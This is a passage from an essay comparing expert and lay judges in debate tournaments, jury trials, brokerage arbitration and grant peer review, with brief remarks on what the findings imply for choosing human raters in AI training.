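| Cars are getting safer anyway | Road deaths have stopped falling | Disputed |
| Laying track will use up the steel needed for bridge repairs, and collapsing bridges will kill 1,000 people a year | None | Dropped |

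In its last speech, the negative drops its other 25 arguments and spends all five minutes on bridges. The affirmative speaks last and could explain that new track would need only a tiny share of the country's steel, but by convention the judge disregards new answers in the final speech. The judge compares the 300 lives that the teams have argued about with the 1,000 that the affirmative has conceded, and votes negative, even if the judge privately finds the bridge argument ridiculous.

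A lay judge with no flow might forget that nobody answered the bridge argument, or might remember but find the argument silly. Either way, the affirmative would probably win. But this judge has just heard a confident speaker talk about collapsing bridges for five minutes, and may assume that the affirmative had no answer. So the weak argument might win here too, for a different reason.

Insiders don't all apply the rule on dropped arguments in the same way. One judge in *Judge Philosophies* warns that dropped arguments alone won't win the round, and that two or three well-developed arguments are better than ten undeveloped ones. But this judge is objecting to debaters who never explain why a dropped argument matters, and the negative team did explain. To reject the bridge argument, the judge would have to bring in outside knowledge about steel, which the rule is meant to discourage.

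The round depended on the first affirmative rebuttal, a five-minute speech. It is one of the most demanding speeches in policy debate, and Cheshier, in *Giving Better 1AR's*, complains that technical problems in it decide too many rounds. A debater can learn to avoid these problems without learning anything about rail or steel.

Skills that win in front of judges who flow can be a handicap elsewhere. Cheshier lists several drawbacks of specialization, including students with excellent reasoning skills who lose moot court competitions because they talk too fast, and students who panic when they have to address a church or civic club. A passage from Ben Lerner's novel *The Topeka School*, reprinted in The 3NR's *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020), describes highly ranked teams that misread their judges and lost in the early rounds. In the logistic model, a fast team's lead in persuasive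 features, g, may be large with experienced judges and negative with parents. If so, much of what the team has learned is specific to one population of judges. Fiction and a coach's recollections are weak evidence for this, though, and neither shows whether the fast team or its slower opponent was right more often.

### Why the style lasts

The fast style persists although many coaches dislike it. In a later column, Cheshier compares it to a tragedy of the commons, because each debater may gain by speeding up even if everyone would prefer slower rounds. He also says it is hard to defend debate as a game of intelligence to a student who has just lost "on pure technique".

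The pool of judges also changes. Cheshier writes that at many tournaments the best coaches in the country don't judge, because they can no longer follow the debates or can't face another dull one. Some hand their programs over to college students and recent graduates. The remaining judges are then younger and closer to the contestants, and they formed their tastes in fast rounds. A judging community can become insular this way without anyone intending to exclude outsiders. Cheshier thinks these young coaches are poorly placed to reform debate, since many of them will stay only briefly and lack a longer view of what it should teach.

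Some regions resisted by restricting travel, discouraging students from attending summer institutes, and enforcing their own norms about speed and evidence. According to Cheshier, this revitalized debate in some areas but kept their brightest students away from the strongest competition. He preferred that policy debaters also compete in individual speaking events, where audiences care about delivery. He noted that this had been normal ten or fifteen years earlier, and doubted that anyone could show the arguments were much worse then.

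### Letting contestants choose

Debaters can learn a lot about a judge before the round begins. For its 2000 championship, CEDA's *Judging Philosophy Statement* told schools that their entries would be incomplete without a typed statement from every judge. The form suggested that judges describe how they see their role and what an affirmative team has to prove. In Texas, the University Interscholastic League (UIL) asks judges to choose between options, and its *CX Judges* lists whether each judge puts communication skills above resolving the issues and the quantity of evidence above its quality. The league's *Judge Philosophy Booklet* (2023) adds each judge's debating experience and a score from 1 to 5 for how acceptable they find particular kinds of argument, such as the kritik, which attacks an assumption or mindset behind the other side's case.

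Publishing judges' preferences seems fair, since nobody wants to lose over a preference they couldn't have known about. It also saves debaters the work of discovering a judge's weaknesses. A debater who reads that a judge values quantity of evidence over quality knows to bring more evidence, even if it is weak.

Mutual preference judging goes further by letting contestants influence who judges them. This doesn't automatically favor insiders. A team that prefers parents can rate them A and rate the fast judges C, though the FGCCFL pilot caps C ratings at a fifth of the pool. If that team meets one with the opposite preferences, the system will look for a judge in between.

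But if nearly every team rates the parents C, there will usually be a judge whom both sides rated A, so the parents will probably judge few rounds. They will have little chance to improve, and next year's teams will have reason to rate them C again. Experienced judges who want to hear important rounds also have a reason to judge the way most teams prefer.

Teams can also use such influence to exclude judges whose views they fear. In Cal State Fullerton's *Debate Needs Diverse Voices* (2021), the coach Shanara Reid-Brinkley says that as Black debaters became more successful, many predominantly white teams began pushing Black judges out on the grounds that they would be biased on racial issues. She adds that Black judges are rare at national tournaments. Limiting strikes therefore offers little protection, because teams that can strike a tenth of the pool can remove every member of a group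 that makes up less than a tenth of it.

### The case for technical judging

The rule about dropped arguments has a reasonable purpose, even though it looks perverse in the rail example. It makes the debaters do all the arguing, which limits how much the judge's prior beliefs can affect the result. A judge who can supply the missing answer about steel can also supply answers for whichever side they already agree with. The debaters would then be arguing against the judge's opinions without knowing what they were.

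The flow may also limit the effect of charm. Cheshier complains that when students look up from their notes, they are likely to see the top of the judge's head, because the judge is busy writing. That is bad training for a public speaker, but it also means that a smile has little effect on the judge. Cheshier's case for teaching eloquence relies on a maxim that audiences dismiss good arguments that sound bad and accept bad ones that sound good. If this is true of ordinary audiences, it counts in favor of judges who try to ignore how arguments sound.

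Defenders of fast speaking argue that it lets debaters introduce more positions and attack bad reasoning more thoroughly, and Cheshier agrees. Others point out that outsiders can't follow particle physics either, and nobody wants to cancel it for that reason. But physicists use their jargon to make predictions that experiments can contradict, while only other debaters check debaters' jargon, so it could become largely useless before anybody noticed.

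Judges aren't always neutral, either. FIRE's *Can you still have a debate in high school debate?*, a podcast episode from a free-speech organization, cites a judge who declared a Marxist-Leninist-Maoist outlook and refused to set it aside when judging. Others announced that they would consider accusations about an opponent's personal behavior. Both guests oppose these trends, and these examples are probably among the worst, so we can't infer from them how common the problem is. But they show that a judge with years of technical training can still let political views decide the round. Disclosure at least gives debaters a chance to avoid such judges, which is the best argument for letting teams strike a few.

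### What debaters and coaches want

Perez, an IPDA coach, interviewed 14 people involved in the format, including students, former competitors and coaches. He recruited them through a mailing list, invitations and personal contacts. One theme he reported was that participants preferred a mixed pool of expert and lay judges.

The people Perez interviewed were more divided than that. Of those he quotes, three wanted a mix of expert and lay judges, three clearly favored experts, and five defended lay judges. The three who favored experts were current or former competitors, while the five who defended lay judges were all coaches or graduate teaching assistants. Perez had few participants and already knew many of them, so the reasons they gave are more useful than these counts, which are weak evidence of what IPDA members want in general.

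The competitors valued experts mainly for their feedback. Moe, a former competitor, recalled a coach who explained after a round how to structure speeches better. Carl, also a former competitor, said he had learned more from expert judges and didn't value lay judging at all. Their argument is more about education than accuracy, because a judge can give excellent advice and still pick the wrong winner.

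Ariel, a student, credited one of his wins to having a former prosecutor as the judge. The debate was about whether the Attorney General was being too soft in the investigation of the January 6th attack on the US Capitol. Perez uses "expert judge" for both the prosecutor, who was a subject expert, and Moe's coach, who was an insider, so a preference for "experts" in these interviews could refer to either kind of knowledge.

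Ariel also complained that lay judges had voted for opponents who spoke faster and cited more evidence. IPDA's founders had expected lay judges to discourage this style of debate. Debaters may misjudge why they lost, but the complaint is plausible, because someone who can't assess the evidence might well take the amount of it as a sign of strength.

The coaches who defended lay judges worried about what expert judges teach debaters to do. Jennifer, a graduate teaching assistant, gave the example of a judge telling a debater, "You failed inherency," which in policy debate means failing to show that something stands in the way of the proposed change. She agreed that a plan has to solve a problem, but objected to judges expecting debaters to use the policy format's checklist and vocabulary. Tara, who directs a college speech program, said the habit spreads when judges pick up techniques from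 other formats and vote for students who use them, and the students take those votes as proof that they are doing it right.

Those who wanted a mix of judges thought it would make debaters more adaptable. Kenneth, a college administrator with long experience of IPDA, said that learning to adapt to whoever is in the room makes people better debaters. A mixed pool might also make it harder for debaters to specialize in one group's weaknesses, but only if they don't know in advance which kind of judge they will get. Otherwise, they can prepare two styles.

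### When both kinds of judge see the same debate

Eric Barnes and Matthew McPartlon reported a more direct comparison in the Monash Debating Review (2014). They used an elite tournament in the British Parliamentary format, where judges rank the four teams in each debate from first to fourth. Its sixteen judges were among the most successful in the world. Barnes and McPartlon recruited 40 people who had never been involved in competitive debate, gave them about half an hour of instruction, and placed them in panels of three at all 20 preliminary debates. The lay and experienced panels watched the same speeches but reached their decisions separately.

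The researchers measured disagreement between two rankings of the same four teams by counting how many of the six possible pairs of teams they put in a different order. Two random rankings would disagree on three pairs on average. The lay and experienced panels disagreed on at most one pair in 44% of comparisons, on two pairs in 28%, and on three or four in the remaining 28%.

Each judge also wrote down a ranking before the panel discussed the debate. On average, two experienced judges on the same panel ordered a pair of teams differently about 33% of the time, compared with 36% for two lay judges and 50% for random rankings. The difference between experienced and lay judges was not statistically significant. None of the experienced panels in the 20 debates started in full agreement, and about 30% of them began with what Barnes and McPartlon call significant or extreme disagreement. This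 surprised the researchers, who had expected shared training to produce more agreement.

Lay judges changed their rankings less after discussion than experienced judges did, reordering 1.3 pairs on average compared with 1.8. Experienced judges may have noticed things in discussion that changed their minds, or they may have talked themselves out of better first impressions. Barnes and McPartlon mention both possibilities and can't tell which is right.

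Even modest disagreements would have changed who advanced. The same team would have finished the preliminary rounds first under either set of judges, but the lay judges would have put the second-placed team fourth and the other two finalists eighth and ninth. Over five debates, a team's total differed by an average of 2.6 points between the two groups, and the average total was 7.5. A tournament is a small sample, so some of this difference would also appear between two panels of equally experienced judges. No debate had two experienced panels, so there is no way to tell how much.

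In the five debates that had two lay panels, those panels disagreed with each other on an average of 0.8 pairs, and with the experienced panels in the same rooms on 1.4. This is consistent with lay and experienced judges having somewhat different tastes, but five debates are too few to be confident.

Lay and experienced judges both gave more points to the last team to speak against the motion and fewer to the team that opened the debate. The bias was stronger among the lay judges, and earlier tournaments had shown the same pattern. Because people with no debate experience shared the bias, Barnes and McPartlon conclude that it probably comes from the speaking positions themselves rather than from habits within the debate community. Adding lay judges to an experienced panel would therefore not cancel it.

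The results may not carry over to American policy debate. British Parliamentary judges are supposed to decide as an ordinary intelligent person would, so both groups were applying the same standard. The lay judges, who were university staff and strong students, were also told to reject any claim that such a person would reject, even if no debater had refuted it. A policy judge who follows the flow does nearly the opposite, accepting arguments that the other side dropped. Researchers could repeat the study on policy debates, telling half of the panels in each group to accept dropped arguments and the other half that they need not. This would separate the effect of the judges' experience from the effect of the rule they follow. Adding motions with known answers would show which combination of experience and rule leads to the correct decision most often.

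## Court records: judges, juries and arbitrators compared

In a jury trial, the presiding judge hears the same witnesses and lawyers as the jurors but leaves the question of guilt to them. Researchers can therefore compare a professional with a group of laypeople by asking the judge what verdict he or she would have given, ideally before the jury announces its own. This paired-verdict design resembles Barnes and McPartlon's experiment, which put lay and experienced panels in the same debates, but it covers far more contests, and the arguers have more at stake.

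Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel made the design famous with *The American Jury* (1966), for which 555 judges reported on 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s. If each hung jury counts as half a conviction and half an acquittal, judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials. The judge would have convicted a defendant whom the jury acquitted in 19%, and acquitted one whom the jury convicted in 3%.

*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the study with felony trials from 2000–01. The National Center for State Courts had collected questionnaires from judges, lawyers and jurors in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC, and asked the judges for their own verdicts before the juries returned theirs. In the 318 trials with enough information, judge and jury agreed 75% of the time. Only the judge would have convicted in 19%, and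 only the jury convicted in 6%.

The averages barely moved in half a century, but agreement between judge and jury varied widely by place. It was 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Phoenix, but only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. In Phoenix, the jury was harsher than the judge in six of the nine disagreements. The local differences may have little to do with the jurors. If Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, lawyers there will consider that when deciding which cases to plea-bargain, so a different mix of cases will reach trial.

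### Where the verdicts diverge

Judges and jurors also rated how strongly the evidence favored each side, on a seven-point scale. The table shows how many disagreements occurred at each level, by judges' ratings and by jurors' ratings.

| Evidence against the defendant | Only the judge would convict | Only the jury convicts | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, in the judge's view | 0 | 5 | 26 |
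| Middling, in the judge's view | 35 | 10 | 149 |
| Strong, in the judge's view | 15 | 1 | 113 |
| Weak, in the jury's view | 9 | 2 | 29 |
| Middling, in the jury's view | 37 | 10 | 149 |
| Strong, in the jury's view | 2 | 3 | 97 |

The rows for weak and strong evidence are hard to interpret. People who find the evidence weak tend to acquit, so sorting trials by the judge's rating makes the judge look lenient in weak cases, and sorting by the jury's rating does the same for the jury. The cases with medium-strength evidence are more informative, because judges were more likely than juries to convict whichever rating was used. When the judge rated the evidence 4 out of 7, about half of juries and 65% of judges convicted. At 5, nearly 80% of juries and over 90% of judges did.

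Juries therefore seem to require more proof than judges, though jurors' own answers to researchers suggest the opposite. In an older experiment that Eisenberg and colleagues cite, judges translated "beyond a reasonable doubt" as an 89% probability of guilt, while jurors put it at 79%. Only 25 jurors took part, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on how anyone who judges, in court or elsewhere, describes their own standards.

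Disagreement between judges and jurors mostly didn't rise with the complexity of the evidence, as it should have if jurors disagreed because they couldn't follow it. Agreement was 76% in trials where the judge considered the evidence simple, 81% where the judge considered it moderately complex, and 54% in highly complex trials, though there were only 13 of those. Complicated law also made little difference. These results are mildly reassuring about lay judges in ordinary felony trials, but they provide little evidence about disputes as technical as the ones that AI developers may want people to judge.

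The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of experience. A trial judge has spent years watching lawyers argue but is rarely an expert on ballistics or medicine. Juries deliberate as a group, so a single juror might differ from a judge more than a jury does, or in another direction. Using the same trials, *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2008) found that 38% of juries included at least one member who would have reached a different verdict alone, and 62% of jurors said they had changed their minds at least once during the case. The judge's verdict was also hypothetical, and some judges might want more proof before actually sending someone to prison.

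### Sentiment or evidence

Kalven and Zeisel thought that close cases "liberated" jurors to follow their feelings about the defendant or the law. They based this on judges' explanations of why juries had disagreed with them. They attributed 54% of the disagreements to different views of the evidence, 40% to the jury's sentiments, and the rest to lawyers of unequal skill and facts that only the judge knew.

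But judges may not know why juries disagree with them. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) reports that judges in the 2000–01 trials correctly predicted the jury's verdict 81% of the time. Always predicting a conviction would have been correct in 70% of the same trials.

Farrell and Givelber instead used jurors' own answers, from 289 trials that ended in a verdict. A defendant's lack of a criminal record was the best and most consistent predictor that the jury would acquit when the judge would have convicted. This happened in 30% of trials where the defendant had no record and in 14% of the others. When jurors thought a case was close, which is when their feelings should matter most, a clean record still predicted this disagreement, but sympathy for the defendant and doubts about the law's fairness did not. Farrell and Givelber conclude that judges and juries weigh the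 same evidence differently.

The sympathy that might lead a juror to acquit is hard to measure after the verdict, though. Jurors filled in their questionnaires then, and they reported less sympathy for defendants they had acquitted than for those they had convicted. Farrell and Givelber suggest that jurors may stop worrying about someone they have let go. A clean record may also help a defendant partly by making jurors sympathetic. Gastwirth and Sinclair reanalyzed Kalven and Zeisel's data and found that judges were more likely to describe the jury as sympathetic if the defendant had no record. The newer data therefore undermine Kalven and Zeisel's explanation more than they establish another.

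Experience might make judges more willing to convict, for good or bad reasons. If most defendants who go to trial are guilty, a judge who has seen hundreds of them may be right to start out more suspicious than a juror. But a judge who works with the same prosecutors and police officers every week may also come to trust them too much. Farrell and Givelber point out that jurors don't know the norms of people who regularly deal with one another in court. Judge and jury verdicts in the same cases fit both explanations, and choosing between them requires some idea of which verdicts were right.

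### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

High agreement between judges and juries can be misleading. They would have agreed in 62% of trials even if each had chosen whom to convict at random, at their actual conviction rates, because both convict most of the time. They could also agree because both believed the same false testimony.

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, nevertheless used agreement rates to learn something about accuracy. Judge and jury disagreed in 23% of the 2000–01 trials, excluding those with hung juries. One of them must have been wrong each time, so the less accurate of the two was wrong in at least half of those trials, or 11.5% of the total. Its accuracy was therefore at most 88.5%, and this limit requires no assumption about how the errors arise.

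Stronger assumptions give a lower figure. Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability p, and that one's errors are independent of the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate r is

r = p² + (1 − p)²

which has the solutions

p = ½ [1 ± √(2r − 1)]

With r at 0.77, p is either 0.87 or 0.13. The agreement rate alone can't rule out 0.13, which would mean that judge and jury were both usually wrong. Spencer takes the larger solution, which gives an accuracy of 87% for these trials and 89% for Kalven and Zeisel's.

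The next table shows four ways 1,000 trials could produce the same 77% agreement. The counts are hypothetical, but they follow from Spencer's equations.

| Assumption | Both right | Only judge right | Only jury right | Both wrong | Jury's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, independent errors | 752 | 115 | 115 | 18 | 87% |
| Judge 10 points more accurate, independent errors | 754 | 166 | 66 | 14 | 82% |
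| Equal accuracy, some shared errors | 705 | 115 | 115 | 65 | 82% |
| Equal accuracy, many shared errors | 645 | 115 | 115 | 125 | 76% |

Spencer argues that 87% probably overstates the jury's accuracy. Judge and jury see largely the same evidence and live in the same community, so they probably share some errors, which raise the agreement rate just as shared correct verdicts do. He also assumes that judges are at least as accurate as juries on average. This is reasonable, since judges know more law and sometimes see evidence the jury doesn't, but anyone asking whether experts judge better can't assume it. If juries are more accurate, 87% is instead an upper limit on the judges' accuracy.

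Shared errors are especially troublesome for oversight games. If an argument deceived experts and lay people equally well, the two groups would still agree often, and a developer who compared them would see nothing wrong. The comparison is better at detecting weaknesses that only one group has.

To separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals, Spencer built a model that treats the defendant's true guilt as a hidden variable. It infers the error rates from the pattern of verdicts and evidence ratings in 271 trials. Spencer (2007), in *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, gives the results for judge and jury side by side:

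| Estimate | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are wrong | 17% | 12% |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 25% | 37% |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 14% | 2% |
| Wrongful convictions per 100 trials | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Wrongful acquittals per 100 trials | 9.8 | 1.3 |

On these figures, the judges are right more often but convict more innocent people, so which group is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrongful conviction does more than two and a half times as much harm as a wrongful acquittal, the juries are better. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which would clearly favor the juries. The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm in AI training, so overall accuracy is not enough to choose between overseers.

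The estimates are uncertain, however. The five-point gap in overall accuracy has a standard error of five points, and the difference in wrongful convictions could also be due to chance. In five trials the jurors rated the evidence as weak but convicted anyway. Without those trials, the estimated share of innocent defendants whom juries convict falls from 25% to 17%. The four courts weren't a random sample, and it isn't clear whether the model's hidden variable represents actual guilt, guilt that the prosecution proved, or a mixture. Spencer says the numbers justify only further studies.

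He suggests adding a third rater, such as a retired judge who sits in the courtroom. With three sets of verdicts, researchers could estimate error rates with fewer assumptions and study how much the errors depend on one another. But a retired judge would probably share many of the presiding judge's habits, so a third rater from a different background might be more useful.

### Courts and their regular users

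Legal scholars have long worried that judges become too close to the people who appear before them. Marc Galanter's 1974 article "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" distinguished people who rarely go to court from those who fight many similar cases. In *Afterword*, Galanter calls them one-shotters and repeat players. A tenant disputing an eviction is usually a one-shotter, while a large landlord is a repeat player.

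Repeat players tend to win. According to *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (2024), governments have generally done better in court than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. This doesn't show that judges favor repeat players, because they have other advantages. A landlord with hundreds of cases, for example, can settle the weak ones, hire specialists and draft leases with future lawsuits in mind. In *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer describe Galanter's explanation of repeat players' success as essentially structural, and much of it would apply even if every judge were impartial.

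Specialized courts are a more direct test of whether a narrow community influences its judges. In *Judicial Specialization, Litigant Influence, and Substantive Policy*, a study of a court that handled customs and patent appeals, the political scientist Lawrence Baum argues that groups of litigants with a common interest have more influence over courts with a narrow remit, and that these courts therefore decide cases differently from general courts. Litigants can gain this influence through appointments. Many groups try to influence who sits on a general court, and their efforts partly cancel out, but a patent court's appointments matter mainly to people with a stake in patents. Influence can also come from the judges' constant contact with the same small group of lawyers.

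Specialized courts can differ from general courts by design as well as through drift. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports Baum's conclusion that the most important motive for creating specialized courts has been to shape the substance of their decisions. If legislators set up a court because they want more convictions or stronger patents, its rulings may lean that way from the start. Baum's *Specializing the Courts* finds that specialization can have fundamental effects under certain conditions, a weaker claim than that specialized courts inevitably serve their regular users.

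### Arbitrators who need to be chosen

The best evidence that judges behave differently when they depend on the contestants comes from private arbitration. American brokerage firms require customers to take disputes to an arbitrator rather than sue. The industry's regulator, FINRA, draws up a random list of arbitrators for each case, and each side can strike some of the names. Arbitrators earn fees only if they are chosen.

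*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied about 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. An arbitrator one standard deviation more favorable to the industry awarded customers 14 percentage points less of what they had claimed, or $33,600 less in a median case. Arbitrators who favored the industry were also 50% more likely to be selected than those who favored consumers.

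An invented list of five arbitrators shows how giving both sides more strikes can help the side that knows more. Suppose the arbitrators would award the customer 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the claim, and each side strikes two. If both sides know this, the firm strikes the two most generous and the customer strikes the two least generous, leaving the one who awards 30%. If only the firm knows, it makes the same strikes, the customer strikes two of the remaining three at random, and the expected award falls to 20%. With one strike each and a random choice among the remaining three, the uninformed customer's expected award would be 25%.

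The data fit this explanation. In cases where Egan and colleagues could see the whole list, firms were better than customers at eliminating arbitrators who favored the other side. Firms' advantage grew with their experience of arbitration and shrank when the customer hired a specialist lawyer. Because FINRA draws the lists at random, it is hard to attribute the pattern to some kinds of dispute attracting harsher arbitrators.

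Strikes can also change how arbitrators behave. In the invented example, the arbitrator who awards 50% is never chosen when the firm is informed, and could get more cases by awarding less. The others have the same incentive, so the whole pool may shift toward the firms. Egan and colleagues built a model in which arbitrators care about both fairness and fees, and fitted it to the data. They estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by about $60,000. About 60% of the difference comes from the firms' better choices within the existing pool and 40% from the shift in the pool itself. That shift affects even well-informed customers. Doubling arbitrators' fees would lower the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would gain more from pleasing the firms.

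The $60,000 figure is less certain than the selection pattern because it depends on how the model represents what arbitrators would otherwise consider fair. Neither finding shows that the lower awards were wrong, since some customers ask for more than they deserve. But the firms gained an advantage by influencing which arbitrators heard their cases, without needing better arguments in the hearing.

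Competition between arbitrators can instead push them toward the middle. When employers and unions choose arbitrators, both sides know the candidates well, so an arbitrator who leans either way will lose work. This safeguard requires the two sides to want different things from a judge. Mutual preference judging in debate therefore lacks it when nearly every team prefers the same kind of judge.

### Jurors sit once

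Jurors don't depend on the parties for future work, even though lawyers can reject some of them without showing cause, through peremptory strikes. Jurors should therefore show almost none of the tilt that came from arbitrators competing for cases.

Lawyers can still influence who sits on a jury, but they know less about potential jurors than brokerage firms know about arbitrators, because most jurors have no record of past decisions. In criminal trials, both sides usually have lawyers who know the local courts, so neither is likely to be as poorly informed as a customer facing a brokerage firm. But if both sides remove the potential jurors they most fear, the jury may lose its most unusual members, including some who would have questioned a mistaken majority.

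Strikes can also do harm when they rely on stereotypes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that lawyers may not strike jurors because of their race. In the 2000–01 trials, the juries that acquitted against the judge's view were 37% Black on average, compared with 20% to 23% in the other groups. But after accounting for the evidence, the charges and the court, Eisenberg and colleagues found no robust sign that juries with more Black members were less likely to convict. A prosecutor who struck Black jurors to get more convictions would have excluded people from jury service for very little gain in convictions.

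People who rate AI systems can resemble arbitrators or jurors. If a developer keeps hiring the raters whose verdicts it likes, those raters have some of the same incentives as arbitrators. New raters drawn at random for each task would be more like jurors, but they would have less opportunity to learn from their mistakes.

### Looking for the effect of rhetoric

When juries disagree with judges, they lean strongly toward acquittal, which suggests that they apply a higher standard of proof. If jurors were simply more easily swayed by a good speaker, they should depart from judges in both directions, depending on which side spoke better. Civil trials are a useful comparison because they use a lower standard, and Farrell and Givelber cite research in which civil disagreements leaned neither way. Eloquence may still explain some disagreements in either direction, and juries would also lean toward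 acquittal if defense lawyers were especially good at persuading them.

Kalven and Zeisel attributed only 4% of disagreements between judge and jury to one lawyer being better than the other, but they relied on judges who had heard the same speeches as the jury and might not have noticed how the speeches affected them. Measuring the effect of a lawyer's presentation would take an experiment that no court could run on a real defendant.

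Checking who was right is difficult too. DNA tests have exposed some wrongful convictions, but cases with usable DNA are unlikely to be typical. In the 2000–01 study, rules protecting participants' confidentiality prevented researchers from checking later whether a higher court had reversed the verdict or a DNA test had contradicted it.

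## Peer review: how a reviewer's distance from the subject changes the verdict

Science sometimes produces later evidence about whether its judges were right, which courts mostly lack. A rejected grant proposal may still lead to a widely cited paper, and other laboratories may fail to replicate a result that reviewers admired. Funders can also choose reviewers at many distances from a subject, from someone who works on the same protein to someone who has never studied the disease. Close reviewers know more about the proposal than distant ones, but they may also want their own subfield to get money and attention, or want a rival to fail.

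Knowledge of a field helps a reviewer approve more good proposals and fewer poor ones, while attachment to the field makes a reviewer approve more of both. In a hypothetical example, a funder receives 100 proposals in one subfield, of which 20 are good. The funder gains a point for each good proposal it funds and loses a point for each poor one, because the money could have gone elsewhere.

| Reviewer | Good proposals approved | Poor proposals approved | Points |
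|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 4 |
| Close, no attachment | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 12 |
| Close, attachment adds 10 percentage points | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 6 |
| Close, attachment adds 20 percentage points | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 0 |

The close reviewer is the better choice unless attachment raises both approval rates by about 13 percentage points or more. The distant reviewer and the unattached close reviewer each approve 20 proposals, so a funder who counted only approvals would miss the difference in their knowledge.

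Researchers who want to separate the effect of a reviewer's knowledge from the effect of attachment to the subject therefore need a measure of which proposals were good, or a pattern that only one of the two would produce. They also have to make sure that close reviewers don't receive better proposals. This could easily happen in ordinary peer review, because administrators match reviewers to proposals by subject, and more reviewers will know a leading scientist's work than a beginner's.

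### When chance picks the reviewers

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues dealt with the matching problem by assigning reviewers at random in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short, single-author proposals for research on endocrine-related disease. The best twelve won $2,500 each and a better chance at a later round worth $1 million.

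The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty to score the proposals. They invited equal numbers of people who had published on the disease, people who had not done so themselves but had co-authored papers with someone who had, and people with no link to it. Each evaluator scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring. Every proposal got about 14 scores, from evaluators at different distances from the subject.

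A librarian tagged each proposal with terms from a standard medical vocabulary, and the researchers measured distance more finely by comparing these with the terms attached to each evaluator's own papers. Evaluators closer to a proposal's subject gave it lower scores. Evaluators who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher on average. After accounting for each proposal's average score and each evaluator's generosity, moving from the closest pairing to the most distant raised the score by 0.86 points, with a standard error of 0.33.

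Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so they relied on other patterns to explain the difference. If distant evaluators were merely less certain, their scores should have scattered more widely around the same average, but the scatter hardly changed with distance. If close evaluators were protecting their careers, they should have reacted most strongly to the very closest proposals, or to ones that were both close and novel. Neither pattern appeared, and the effect did not depend on seniority or gender. The researchers concluded that specialists probably notice more flaws. A non-specialist can see why a cure would be valuable but may miss the reasons an experiment won't work.

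This is plausible, but the case against rivalry is indirect, because rivalry that increased gradually with closeness could produce the same pattern. Harsher scores are also not necessarily more accurate, and if specialists took one point off every proposal, the same proposals would win.

However, using only the closest specialists' scores would have moved the average proposal 32 places in the ranking of 150. Some of that movement must be noise, since fewer scores went into the specialists' ranking. But when the researchers removed some of the noise, the specialists' ranking of the best proposals moved further from the general one. They take this as a sign that specialists can see fine differences between good proposals, though nobody checked either ranking against what the research later achieved.

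Boudreau and colleagues also studied how evaluators treated novelty, which they measured by how many pairs of a proposal's subject terms had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty helped, but the most novel fifth of proposals did badly. Over the whole range, the estimated penalty for novelty was 2.67 points, and it was no smaller among close evaluators than among distant ones. The researchers couldn't assign novelty at random, and they concede that very novel ideas may really do worse on average. If they don't, the penalty is a systematic error that experts at every distance share, and choosing closer or more distant experts wouldn't fix it.

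### When reviewers know the applicant's work

Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, had a rough measure of quality, which Boudreau and colleagues lacked. Li studied 93,558 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for its main grant to individual laboratories, which averages $1.7 million. Committees of active scientists score these applications, and the NIH funds them almost strictly in order of score. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

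Judging a committee requires knowing how good the rejected applications were as well as the funded ones. Li could measure both because the grant requires such strong preliminary results that applicants have often nearly finished the research when they apply, and they usually publish it whether or not they get the grant. Li measured an application's quality by counting citations to papers the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, which is generally too soon for the grant to have paid for them.

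Good scientists get cited more, so applicants who are close to many reviewers may simply be better. To account for this, Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and typically give the first assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members assess only one or two. Suppose two reviewers have cited Ana and two have cited Ben, but both of Ana's are permanent members and only one of Ben's is. The committee knows them about equally well, but the reviewers who know Ana's work have more influence over the decision. Li found that applicants like Ana and Ben had similar records and submitted applications of similar quality.

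For a given number of citing reviewers, each additional permanent member among them raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or about 3%. Li split this effect into attachment and knowledge, much as in the invented table. Attachment accounted for 0.5 percentage points, about as much as 75 more citations would have added. Knowledge made funding depend more on quality. An extra 100 citations raised an applicant's chance by 0.67 percentage points if no permanent member had cited the applicant, and by 1.09 if one had.

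Li then estimated what would have happened if the committees had treated these applicants like any others. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have earned 2% to 3% fewer citations. The reviewers' knowledge therefore helped slightly more than their attachment hurt. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li writes cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li adds that a field that looks like a club may discourage newcomers from entering, an effect the citation figures don't measure.

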